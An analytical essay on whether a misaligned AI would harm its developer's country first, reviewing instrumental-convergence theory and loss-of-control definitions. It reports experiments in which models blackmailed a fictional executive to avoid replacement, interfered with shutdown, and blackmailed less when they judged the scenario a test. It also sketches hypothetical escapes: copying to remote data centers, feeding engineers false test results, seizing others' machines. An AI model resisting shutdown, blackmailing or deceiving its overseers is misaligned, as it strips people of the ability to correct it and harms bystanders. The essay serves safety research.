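# Whether a misaligned AI would harm the country that built it first

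## The argument that the builder's own country is hit first

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not accept. The parties best placed to stop one are the company that built it, the operators of the data centers that run it, and the governments over both. If the system's goals required it to keep running, it would have to overcome these parties first, and many of them would be in the country that built it. On this reasoning, a state that rushes to build a dangerous system mainly endangers itself.

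A government has a selfish reason for caution if it expects a misaligned AI to hurt the builder's own people first. If it instead expects every country to suffer alike, it may think that holding back gains it little, since a rival's failure would do the same damage.

Suppose a company in country A trains a system. It runs some copies in a data center at home and others in country B, where electricity is cheaper, and it sells access worldwide, including to a hospital network in country C. The system turns out to have a goal that nobody meant to give it, and shutting it down would stop it from pursuing that goal. The company's engineers can withdraw the model everywhere. The operators in A and B can each cut the power to their own machines, and their governments can order them to do so. The hospital can only close its account. Nearly everyone who could shut the system down is therefore in A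 or B, but the first people hurt may be somewhere else. If the system needs more computing power than its operators allow and seizes the hospital's machines to get it, the patients in C, who had no way to stop it, suffer first.

Experts disagree about whether anyone will ever build a system able to do such things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, found that some specialists think extreme outcomes are plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it judged that the systems of its day could not yet cause such outcomes. The argument about the builder's country concerns only where the harm would fall if a capable misaligned system existed.

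### Misalignment and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "misaligned" more broadly, for a tendency to act against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The narrower meaning, which covers only the developers' intentions, suits this question better. Under the broader one, a system that faithfully served its builder's government at everyone else's expense would count as misaligned with society, but the harm would fall abroad, as intended.

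Misalignment can arise without malice. Developers may train a system on an imperfect measure of what they want. In one experiment described in the same survey, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without making them right more often. A system may also learn the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Such goals are unlikely to single out a country. If the harm from such a system falls on its builder, the reason must be who stands in its way or what it can easily reach.

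The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Other definitions are broader. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies the term when the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert what the system does. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 is broader still and would count a system that behaves contrary to instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes work on the subject for often leaving control undefined.

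The order of events depends on how loss of control is defined. If it means that the operator can no longer stop the system, then engineers who are locked out have lost control even if their government can still cut the power. If it means that nobody can stop the system, loss of control happens only after everyone who might have stopped it has failed, and anything the system did to get past them came earlier. A state could therefore suffer serious harm from a system that it later stopped.

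People could also lose control of AI passively, by relying on it for so many decisions that they stop supervising it. The argument is weak in this case, because the system would not need to act against people who no longer try to stop it.

### Obstacles, targets and victims

The developing state is where the company or agency that built the system is based. A hosting state has data centers on its territory that run the system. In the example, A is both a developing and a hosting state, and B is only a hosting state. The controllers are those who can stop or change the system: the developer, the data-center operators and the authorities over both.

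A controller may be in the way without coming to harm, so it helps to distinguish obstacles, targets and victims. An obstacle is a party that could prevent the system from reaching its goal, such as the operator in B with a hand on the power supply. A target is a party the system deliberately acts against by deceit, coercion or force, such as an engineer in A to whom it sends falsified test results. A victim is anyone who comes to harm, whether or not the system acted against them. The patients in C are only victims. They are in the position of the ants in Stephen Hawking's comparison, repeated in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), in which the builder of a hydroelectric dam floods an anthill without hating ants.

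### The five premises

No published work seems to set out the whole argument that the builder's country is hit first. Several authors defend parts of it, usually for other purposes. Put together, the parts run as follows:

1. A misaligned system has reason to resist whatever can stop it.
2. Its developer, the data centers that run it and the government of the state they are in can stop it soonest.
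3. The system deals with the nearest threat first.
4. Dealing with a threat means harming it.
5. That harm falls mainly on the developing state.

The argument from resistance has the most theory behind it. It rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) adds that people would probably use whatever power they have to disable or correct misaligned systems, which gives those systems an incentive to take that power away. The paper is referring to humans in general. The argument singles out the builder's country by adding the premise that the engineers there, who can switch the system off, could act soonest.

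The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to that premise in its list of the capabilities a system would need to cause loss of control. One is the ability to prevent "deployers and other actors" from taking countermeasures. Deployers are the companies that put a system into use, and they may be in any country. The "other actors" could include a foreign government willing to sabotage a data center, and that government might move faster than a home government that does not yet know anything is wrong.

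Even if the earlier steps of the argument are true, dealing with the nearest threat first may not be the system's best strategy. The nearest controller may also be the hardest to overcome, or a move against it may alert the others. In either case, the system might do better to place a copy of itself abroad and leave its developer alone for as long as possible.

A misaligned AI might also deal with a threat without hurting anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three things a misaligned system might do to keep pursuing its goal: give false information, conceal its actions, and resist shutdown. An engineer who believes a false report is no longer an obstacle and is not immediately harmed. Anyone who claims that dealing with a threat means harming it therefore has to explain why deceit would not be enough, or why the AI would eventually turn to coercion or force.

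To move from particular people to a country, the last premise assumes that the controllers are in the developing state, although some of them may be in B. It also assumes that the harm stays where the controllers are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the severity of a loss of control would depend on how critical the processes are in which a system works, what it has access to and what it has permission to do. A customer country can be more exposed than the builder on all three counts. A country that lets an imported system manage its electricity grid has more to lose than a developing state whose citizens mostly use the same system for office work.

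### Acted against first, harmed first, harmed most

The premises are easy to accept together because the conclusion is vague. "Hit first" may mean that the system acts against the builder's country before any other, that the country suffers harm before any other, or that it suffers more than any other.

The country the system acts against first, the country it harms first and the country it harms most can all be different. For example, the system might spend its first month feeding false test results to the engineers in A, which is an act against A but hurts nobody. It then seizes the hospital's computers, and C suffers the first harm. When the operator in B finally tries to cut the power, the system disables the local grid to stop other machines from being used against it, and B suffers the most. Each of the three could be called the country that was hit first, though A suffers nothing worse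 than embarrassment to the company.

The system will act first against the state that built it if it resists being stopped, if the parties able to stop it soonest are in that state, and if it deals with the nearest threat before others. That state will be the first to suffer harm only if the system's way of dealing with its controllers also injures them, and if it has not already injured a bystander elsewhere. The state will suffer the most only if the harm stays concentrated there as it grows, which does not follow from the order of events.

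Concentration of harm is the share of the world's total harm, up to a given date, that falls on one state. This share can change with the date chosen. Suppose the system does $10 billion of damage in its first week, $9 billion of it to A. The concentration in A is then 90 percent. If a year later the total has reached $1 trillion and A's losses have reached $60 billion, the concentration is 6 percent. A was hit first and its losses have grown, but 94 percent of the total harm has fallen elsewhere.

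### Partial statements in the literature

The Center for AI Policy's short post *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (August 2024) comes closest to stating this argument directly. The Center, an American advocacy group, was addressing people who want the United States to build powerful AI before China does. In all of the post's examples, a state gives a misaligned system a task. If asked to hack an enemy's servers, the system may hack its owner's instead. If asked to build power plants, it may take most of the electricity to extend its own running time. If asked to design bioweapons, it may well release plagues in its owner's country.

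The Center for AI Policy says the system would hack its owner's servers because that is where it can most easily seize control of its reward function, the score that measures how well it is doing. This argument points to the same country as the five premises, but for a different reason. The owner is harmed because it has something useful to the system within easy reach, and it would be harmed even if it could not switch the system off. There is no reason why the plague should start in the owner's country.

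The post's conclusion is also weaker than its imagery. It compares misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad, which would kill the crew and leave the enemy untouched, but it concludes only that the builders are "just as likely to get hurt as their opponents". Equal danger would be enough for the Center's purpose, which was to show that a state gains nothing by winning a race to a system it cannot direct. But equal danger does not support the idea that the builder is hurt first or most.

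Other work considers the threat from one state's point of view without comparing it with other states'. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a rogue AI could pose "state-level threats to the United States" and might be impossible to deter. That may be true, but it could be true of every other state too. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI-related threats, includes a more useful hypothetical takeover story. The AI first sets up a smaller system on a remote data center, beyond its developer's supervision. A pandemic then disrupts infrastructure around the world and leaves the government less able to find the system or respond to it. The AI's obstacles are an American company and the American government, which fits the five premises. However, the pandemic harms people everywhere, and the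 first thing the developer loses is oversight.

Most accounts of the danger concern humanity as a whole rather than particular countries. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews published accounts of how the danger could arise, and those it describes involve the loss of human control or the disempowerment of humanity. In Anthony Aguirre's, for instance, the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, none of which depends on where a system was built. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports some scientists' fear that a rogue AI, rather than the United States or China, may win the race, and Rendall and colleagues likewise write of a race that all humanity could lose. One country could still be harmed first. But these accounts weaken the claim that the builder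 would suffer most, at least if the outcome is extinction, since every country would then lose everything.

In some of these accounts, it is hard even to identify where the takeover would start. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann distinguish a sudden takeover, in which a few misaligned systems rapidly invent powerful new technologies, from a gradual erosion of human control by millions or billions of copies at work across society. The sudden version involves a laboratory, so there is a controller closest to the systems. In the gradual version, the copies are already spread among customers and gain power from many institutions in many countries at once.

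Other authors expect the heaviest harm to fall outside the builder's country. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), on legal liability for AI harms that cross borders, finds vulnerability especially acute in "downstream adopter states", which use systems built elsewhere and often lack the means to audit or monitor them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly similarly worry about disproportionate harm to the communities least equipped to recover. The liability paper covers misuse and ordinary failures as well as misalignment, so its findings don't show where a system resisting shutdown would do its damage. But a weak regulator or an unguarded hospital network is vulnerable whatever the cause, and a builder with the best engineers and the most money for repairs may recover from an attack that a customer could not.

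## Why a misaligned system would resist being stopped

The argument begins with the premise that a misaligned system has reason to resist whatever can stop it. Having a goal that it can reach by continuing to act is enough to give it that reason, even if it does not fear death, because anyone who stops it keeps it from reaching the goal.

This reasoning is nearly twenty years old, and philosophers have recently found gaps in it. In experiments, some AI models have resisted shutdown or replacement, although it is unclear whether they did so for the reasons the theory gives.

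### From a goal to self-preservation

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. In a talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that always takes the actions most likely to win it chess games. Because the robot can't play chess when it is turned off, it would try to stop anyone from turning it off, even if its programmers never gave it a goal of survival.

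By the same reasoning, a system has grounds to protect its goal. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The altered agent would be content, but the original agent would judge that future disastrous by its present goal, so it has reason to prevent the change. A developer who discovers that a system is misaligned will probably want to retrain it, which would threaten the system's goal in the same way.

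Omohundro argued that space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, and that a robot whose only goal is to play chess would have no reason to avoid hurting people to get them. He concluded that it would try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He began with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake). For example, a very intelligent system's only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. Such a system would still be partly predictable because of instrumental convergence.

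Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future has a reason to preserve itself, even if it places no value on its own survival. If it is still around later, it will often be able to make success more likely. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most adults, for example, file a tax return because failing to do so would interfere with their other plans, not because they feel an urge to file.

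Bostrom considers protecting goals more fundamental than survival, at least for software. A program that can copy itself exactly has little reason to care about any particular machine. If the operator in country A cuts the power to the company's copies there, the system loses some computing capacity, but the copies in country B keep working toward the same goal. If the company retrains every copy, none of them will pursue the old goal. The system therefore has far more reason to resist retraining than to resist the loss of one data center.

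Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence's demand for resources might have no natural limit. It could always use more matter and energy to build backup systems and defenses, and mature technology would let it do so with little effort. But he made exceptions for agents that cannot easily acquire resources and for agents that compete with others of similar power. Both exceptions would apply to a system that still depends on a company's data centers and on governments that tolerate it. Such a system may have good reason to avoid shutdown but no reason to seize every resource it can reach.

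The argument also assumes that the system plans. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, restricts the claim to agents that are suitably strategic and intelligent and engage in suitable kinds of planning. A system that answers one question at a time, without predicting what happens afterward, may be misaligned in that it gives harmful answers, but it has nothing to gain from staying on.

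### A fork with four outcomes

Omohundro and Bostrom relied on examples and informal reasoning. Turner, Smith and colleagues turned part of the argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They asked whether avoiding shutdown would be the best course for most of the goals an agent might have, rather than what an agent with a particular goal would do.

Suppose an agent can choose between permanent shutdown and going to a junction, from which it can move on to a library, a garden or a workshop and stay there. The agent assigns a value to each of these four outcomes, but an observer does not know the values. If they are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome has a one-in-four chance of being the most valuable, so going to the junction is the agent's best choice three times in four. If the junction led to 99 outcomes instead of three,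 avoiding shutdown would be best 99 times in 100.

The general result does not require independent draws. Any four different values, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in six of these, and another outcome gets it in the remaining 18. Even without counting, it is clear that the assignments that favor shutdown can never be the majority. Swapping shutdown's value with the library's turns each of them into a separate assignment in which the library is best, which favors avoiding shutdown.

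Turner and colleagues prove a version of this for much larger environments. They start with any set of beliefs about the agent's goals and consider every way of rearranging which outcomes receive which values. At least as many of these rearrangements favor avoiding shutdown as favor shutdown. They illustrate the result with Pac-Man. A player who walks into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Staying alive is better under most ways of scoring the game, including ones that look nothing like the real score.

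The paper treats avoiding shutdown as a case of seeking power, which it defines as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It measures the power of a position by averaging the best result an agent could get from there over many possible goals. If each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, a dead end such as shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A position where the agent can choose between two lasting outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. This is a narrower idea than political power, because an agent can have more of it by avoiding shutdown without having power over anyone.

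The result about shutdown rests on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- The agent acts optimally. It never makes a mistake in pursuing its goal.
- The agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, so that anything it gains or loses along the way makes no difference.
- Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, and the agent could reach other lasting outcomes instead.
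- Every rearrangement of the values counts equally when the researchers speak of "most" goals.

Real systems break most of these conditions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot observe everything in most real tasks and that even very good trained systems are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they have not proved it. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. That would bring the result much closer to Bostrom's warning, but they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense takes power from others.

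This result depends heavily on how much the agent cares about the future. An agent that cares only about its very next state compares the value of being at the junction with the value of being shut down. If these are again independent draws from one distribution, each is higher half the time, and the three-in-four advantage disappears.

### What the counting can predict

The three-in-four figure depends on how an observer divides the future into outcomes, so it is not a reliable forecast. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) shows this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. He replaces the shutdown state with a closed network of harmless states, in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals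 favor entering it.

In the fork example, suppose we replace shutdown with Dreamland, where the agent can choose one of nine kinds of sheep to count forever. There are now nine final outcomes inside Dreamland and three beyond the junction. If the agent's values for these outcomes are independent, the best outcome lies inside Dreamland nine times in 12. This reverses the odds, even though the agent is as harmless in Dreamland as it would be if shut down.

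Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem then face a dilemma. If the counting is reliable, engineers could solve the problem by offering their systems a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see little difference between counting one kind of sheep and counting another, its values for those outcomes are not independent, and it was a mistake to count them separately. But the same doubt applies to the outcomes beyond the junction, since an agent that cares only about books may regard the garden and the workshop as equally useless.

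He also doubts that imagining an agent's values rearranged tells us much about the agent if it acquired those values through training. A man who helps an old woman across the street could in theory have valued robbing her instead. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal. That does not mean he was likely to become one, because his upbringing did not shape his values at random. Developers likewise try to train systems toward particular goals.

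Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that some arrangements of values are more likely in practice than others and that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but reply that it may still be hard to find goals that do not reward harmful power-seeking. This reply is somewhat persuasive for a misaligned system, since its developers have by definition failed to give it the goal they intended. But even a failed attempt does not produce a goal at random. For example, the coin-collecting agent that kept going to the old spot had the wrong goal, but one close to what its developers had in mind.

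The theorem shows that a system could have reason to avoid shutdown without malice or an instruction to survive, but it does not give the probability that a particular company's system will have such a reason.

### Survival, options and goals can come apart

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow granted the assumption that Thorstad rejects. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and used decision theory to work out what she would probably do. He found that in a single choice between two acts, Sia has no bias toward either, because for every set of desires that favors one act, an equally probable set favors the other.

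Gallow found that once Sia has more options or a series of choices to make, she would lean toward acts that leave less to chance, keeping her present desires, and choices that allow her more choices later. He did not find a general bias toward survival, technology or resources.

In the example above, the junction is attractive because it leaves the agent more choices later, so the agent compares shutdown with the best of three alternatives. Gallow objects that having more choices is different from staying alive. Suppose that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one of her possible plans takes the safe option at once, and all the others begin with a round of roulette. If her desires are random and other things are equal, she is much more likely to play than to take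 the safe option. Whether she protects herself therefore depends on the choices the situation gives her.

Usually, shutdown closes off a system's choices, staying on keeps them open, and neither is a gamble. In such cases, Gallow's result and Turner's both suggest that the system would favor staying on. The two results differ when resistance is risky. If a failed escape would lead the company to delete every copy, a cautious system might keep more choices open by cooperating.

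Gallow's result about desires gives the premise better support. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and later choose between two prizes, or accept new desires that will certainly make her choose the first prize. Because she may also care whether her desires have changed, there are three possible outcomes, two if she keeps her desires and one if she changes them. If the values of these outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, there is a two in three chance that the best one requires her to keep her desires. Gallow accepts that such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change what it wants, as the developer of a misaligned system would be trying to do.

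Other philosophers reject even this. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means, but an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal to pursue. Someone who gives up on becoming a pianist is not irrational to stop practicing.

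The premise is about what a system would do, but the objection is about what rationality requires. An agent that chooses between futures by its present goal may still protect that goal, even if abandoning it would break no rule. The objection also doesn't apply to self-preservation, because an agent that lets someone turn it off still has its goal at that moment and is giving up the means to reach it.

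Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the critics and the defenders. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but he doubts how much it helps to predict behavior, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The idea predicts behavior better when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. In the argument about the builder's country, the premise that a misaligned system would resist being stopped would then be weakest for systems that people could still stop easily.

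### Goals that give little reason to resist

Something can be useful for a goal without being worth pursuing. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him with his plans, but he won't try to become one because the time it would take matters more to him than the money. Thorstad makes the same distinction and adds that, although money would help with many of his goals, he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Someone willing to rob a bank might still have no interest in ruling the world.

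Thorstad mainly argues that neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorem shows that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The premise that a misaligned system would resist being stopped is a much weaker claim, since a system could lie to an engineer to avoid retraining and have no further ambitions. However, his point about competing values also applies to small acts of resistance. A system that wants to finish its work but also cares about honesty may let the engineer retrain it, just as most people who could use more money do not steal.

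Short-term goals also weaken the reason to resist. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving her own intelligence would only delay the delivery. She still has a reason to avoid being switched off on the way to the store, since she couldn't deliver the milk if she were off. But that reason lasts only until the errand is done, and a plan to resist would defeat its purpose if it took longer than walking to the store.

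An agent with a limited goal may never stop working on it if it has unlimited time. Bostrom considers an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specifications. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent will keep checking if doing so doesn't interfere with anything else it wants. It would therefore still have a reason to prevent an engineer from switching it off.

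The paperclip maker becomes harmless if its goal includes even a small penalty for further checking, or if it stops checking once success is probable enough. Designers could try to build in such a penalty, but this offers only limited reassurance about a misaligned system, because its goal is not the one they chose. A company may intend to build a system that runs short errands and accidentally train one whose goals extend to next year.

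In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows how hard it is to design a useful agent that is indifferent to its off switch. He proves that agents whose preferences meet some ordinary-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give up something they value to do so. He proposes dropping one of the conditions by training an agent to have preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between a longer run and a shorter one. Such an agent could try hard to do its job in the time it has without giving up anything to get more time.

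If the proposal works, resistance to shutdown results from particular kinds of preferences, and developers could avoid it. The premise would then hold only for systems that had the wrong goal and had also failed to learn this indifference correctly.

### Models that faced replacement

In a small test, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as evidence that language models understand instructions too well to pursue a badly stated goal regardless of the harm.

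It is easier for a model to state the right moral reasons than to act on them, and the best-known experiments on resistance tested how models acted. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), the AI company Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies where all the people were fictional. In one scenario, a model controlled a company's email and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. The model could let the replacement go ahead or blackmail him over the affair.

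Many of the models blackmailed the executive. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 79 percent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong and then did it anyway. This weakens Thorstad's inference from GPT-4o's answer, although blackmailing one fictional man is far less extreme than giving everyone cancer.

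Anthropic varied the scenario to find out what caused the blackmail. When the model faced no replacement and had no goal that conflicted with the company's plans, it almost never blackmailed anyone, so having access to a secret was not enough to cause the behavior. Direct instructions against such behavior reduced the rate of blackmail but did not eliminate it.

Another variation fits the theory less well. Anthropic told models that the replacement would pursue the same goal, and many of them still resorted to blackmail. On Bostrom's account, an agent that cares only about its goal has no reason to resist being replaced by an equally capable successor that shares it. The models may have valued their own continuation for its own sake, or they may have continued the story the way similar stories in their training data tend to go. In either case, instrumental reasoning does not fully explain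 their resistance.

Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested shutdown more directly. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (July 2025), it gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, the number fell to seven.

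The drop from 79 to seven can be read in two ways. The more worrying reading is that o3 sometimes disobeyed a plain instruction in order to finish some unimportant arithmetic. The other is that most of the resistance came from conflicting orders, since the model had a task to complete and, in the original version, nobody had told it whether the task or the shutdown mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind defended the second reading in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025). When they reran the test with instructions that the shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared.

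Palisade later tested more models and wordings, and reported that some models still interfered after explicit instructions not to. Ambiguous instructions therefore seem to explain much but not all of the behavior. Even a model that removes an obstacle because it takes its assigned task too seriously gives the premise some support, since it behaves much as Omohundro predicted the chess robot would. But the tendency is weak if a single clear sentence is enough to stop it.

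### How far the experiments can be trusted

Critics object that these situations are contrived. Anthropic's scenario put the threat and the means of blackmail in the same small set of emails and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Real offices have thousands of irrelevant messages, and a real assistant could usually raise its concerns with someone. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was artificial and said at the time that it knew of no such behavior in real use. The 96 percent rate therefore describes what a model did in one carefully built situation and doesn't estimate how often the same model would blackmail a customer.

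The experiments show that a language model can act against the person replacing it. Their contrived setups are less of a problem for this claim, which is only about what is possible. The experiments do not show how common the conditions for this behavior are, and nothing about them suggests that the models had formed a long-term plan.

Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was in an evaluation. Critics who think the models were only playing a role would expect more blackmail when the model believed that nothing was at stake.

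For this comparison, the researchers sorted the runs afterward by what the model wrote and did not control what it believed. Something else, such as more careful reasoning, may have led the model both to notice the test and to refrain from blackmail. But if noticing a test itself makes models behave better, tests of models that are better at spotting them will understate how much those models would resist in real use. A low blackmail rate in a newer model could mean that its training worked or that it has learned to spot the scenario.

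The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Some of the models resisted replacement or shutdown under some conditions, and how often they did so varied greatly with the wording and the setting. These results make it plausible that a capable misaligned system would resist being stopped if shutdown would defeat its goal, but they do not show that nearly all such systems would.

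### Whom a system would resist, and how

Instrumental convergence gives a system a reason to resist interference, whoever it comes from. Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a state that the agent can enter or avoid, and their model includes no engineers, operators or governments. Their theorem therefore cannot show whether the system would act first against the company in A, the data center in B or neither.

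The experiments also don't show whether a misaligned AI would harm the builder's country first. In Anthropic's scenario, the executive responsible for replacing the model was also the person it could blackmail. Palisade's models faced a single shutdown mechanism. No model had to choose between a nearby controller who was hard to influence and a distant one who was easy to deceive, which is the choice that matters for the builder's country.

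How a misaligned system would resist is equally uncertain. Bostrom warns that an agent's instrumental reasons do not make its specific actions predictable, since it may find ways to act on them that people have not considered. The chess robot could avoid being turned off by fighting its owner, copying itself to another machine, or persuading him that it was working perfectly.

An AI system could seek power without destroying everyone else who has it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which often seek power without destroying all their competitors, partly because they may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI system might also value people's welfare, or it might find violence unnecessary. The models that interfered with shutdown in Palisade's tests did so without hurting anyone, and the fictional executive in Anthropic's experiment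 could have kept his secret by leaving the old model in place.

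## Who could stop it soonest

The argument's second premise is that a system's developer, the operators of the data centers that run it and the government of the country they are in can stop it sooner than anyone else. Physical distance matters little. An engineer on another continent who is able to withdraw a model can stop it sooner than a police officer outside the data center who doesn't know what is running inside.

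### Noticing, being able and being willing

To stop a system within a given period, a party must notice the danger in time, be able to stop the system and be willing to do so. Its nearness is the probability that it notices, times the probability that it is able to act if it has noticed, times the probability that it is willing to act if it has noticed and is able. The figures below are invented for illustration. They describe the first week after a system running in a data center in its developer's own country begins to act on a goal that nobody meant to give it.

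| Party | Notices in time | Able | Willing | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| Host government | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.11 |
| Foreign state | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

On these figures, the developer is more than four times as likely as the host government to stop the system, and more than fifty times as likely as a foreign state.

The calculation multiplies the factors, so one very low value outweighs two high ones. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the legal power to halt machines, describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes. Some tried to help, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. The man later died. The riders could see him and could have stopped the escalator,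 but their chance of doing so turned out to be close to zero.

The gap between the parties also depends on the length of the period. Over a month, the government has more time to learn what is happening. If its chance of noticing rises to 0.7 and the developer's to 0.8, the products become 0.39 and 0.65, which leaves the developer still ahead but by much less.

### What the developer can do

A developer normally holds its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer can watch what the model does, retrain it or withdraw it from customers.

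A company can withdraw an AI model within hours of a government order, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The US Commerce Department had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government had been worried about a method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic later trained a filter to block that method and restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on July 1.

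The 0.9 for the developer's ability therefore seems reasonable for an ordinary model that customers reach over the internet. But neither model was trying to stay in operation, so the episode is weak evidence about a system that has spent weeks preparing for a withdrawal.

Withdrawing a model may also leave part of the system running. An AI agent usually consists of a model and a separate program that sends the model requests and acts on its answers, often on another company's machines. Perez lists six places where someone could halt such an agent: the model, the program's connections to outside tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the chips in those servers and the power supply. The developer typically controls only the model and the servers that run it. If the developer stops these, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received.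 Halting the agent at any of the six places will not recall a payment or message that has already been sent.

A developer that has published a model's weights is much less able to stop the model, because it can't withdraw copies that other people run on their own machines. The developer may understand the model best and still be unable to stop it at all.

### Systems that only the developer can see

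Companies use their most advanced systems themselves before they sell them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues call this internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), and define it as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. They expect the world's most capable systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be released.

Their reason is commercial. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers. A company whose system can do their work will improve its next system faster and widen its lead, so it may prefer to keep the system to itself rather than sell it. That incentive grows as the system gets better at AI research.

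During internal deployment, outsiders have almost no chance of noticing that a system is misaligned. Customers can't report strange behavior because they have never used the system, and independent researchers can't test it. A government learns only what the company chooses or is obliged to tell it. In the invented example, if internal use lowers the host government's chance of noticing from 0.2 to 0.02, its chance of stopping the system falls to about 0.01, the same as the foreign state's. The developer's chance remains 0.49. The premise is most convincing in this situation, at least as applied to the developer.

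However, the developer may be the only one able to observe the system and still fail to notice that it is misaligned. Stix and colleagues worry about a system that covertly pursues its own goals while the company uses it to automate research, perhaps including research on detecting such systems. Anthropic acknowledges in its safety policy, which Perez quotes, that future systems may do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments while also being good at deception. In that case, the developer would be best placed to stop the system only because everyone else would be even less likely to notice the problem.

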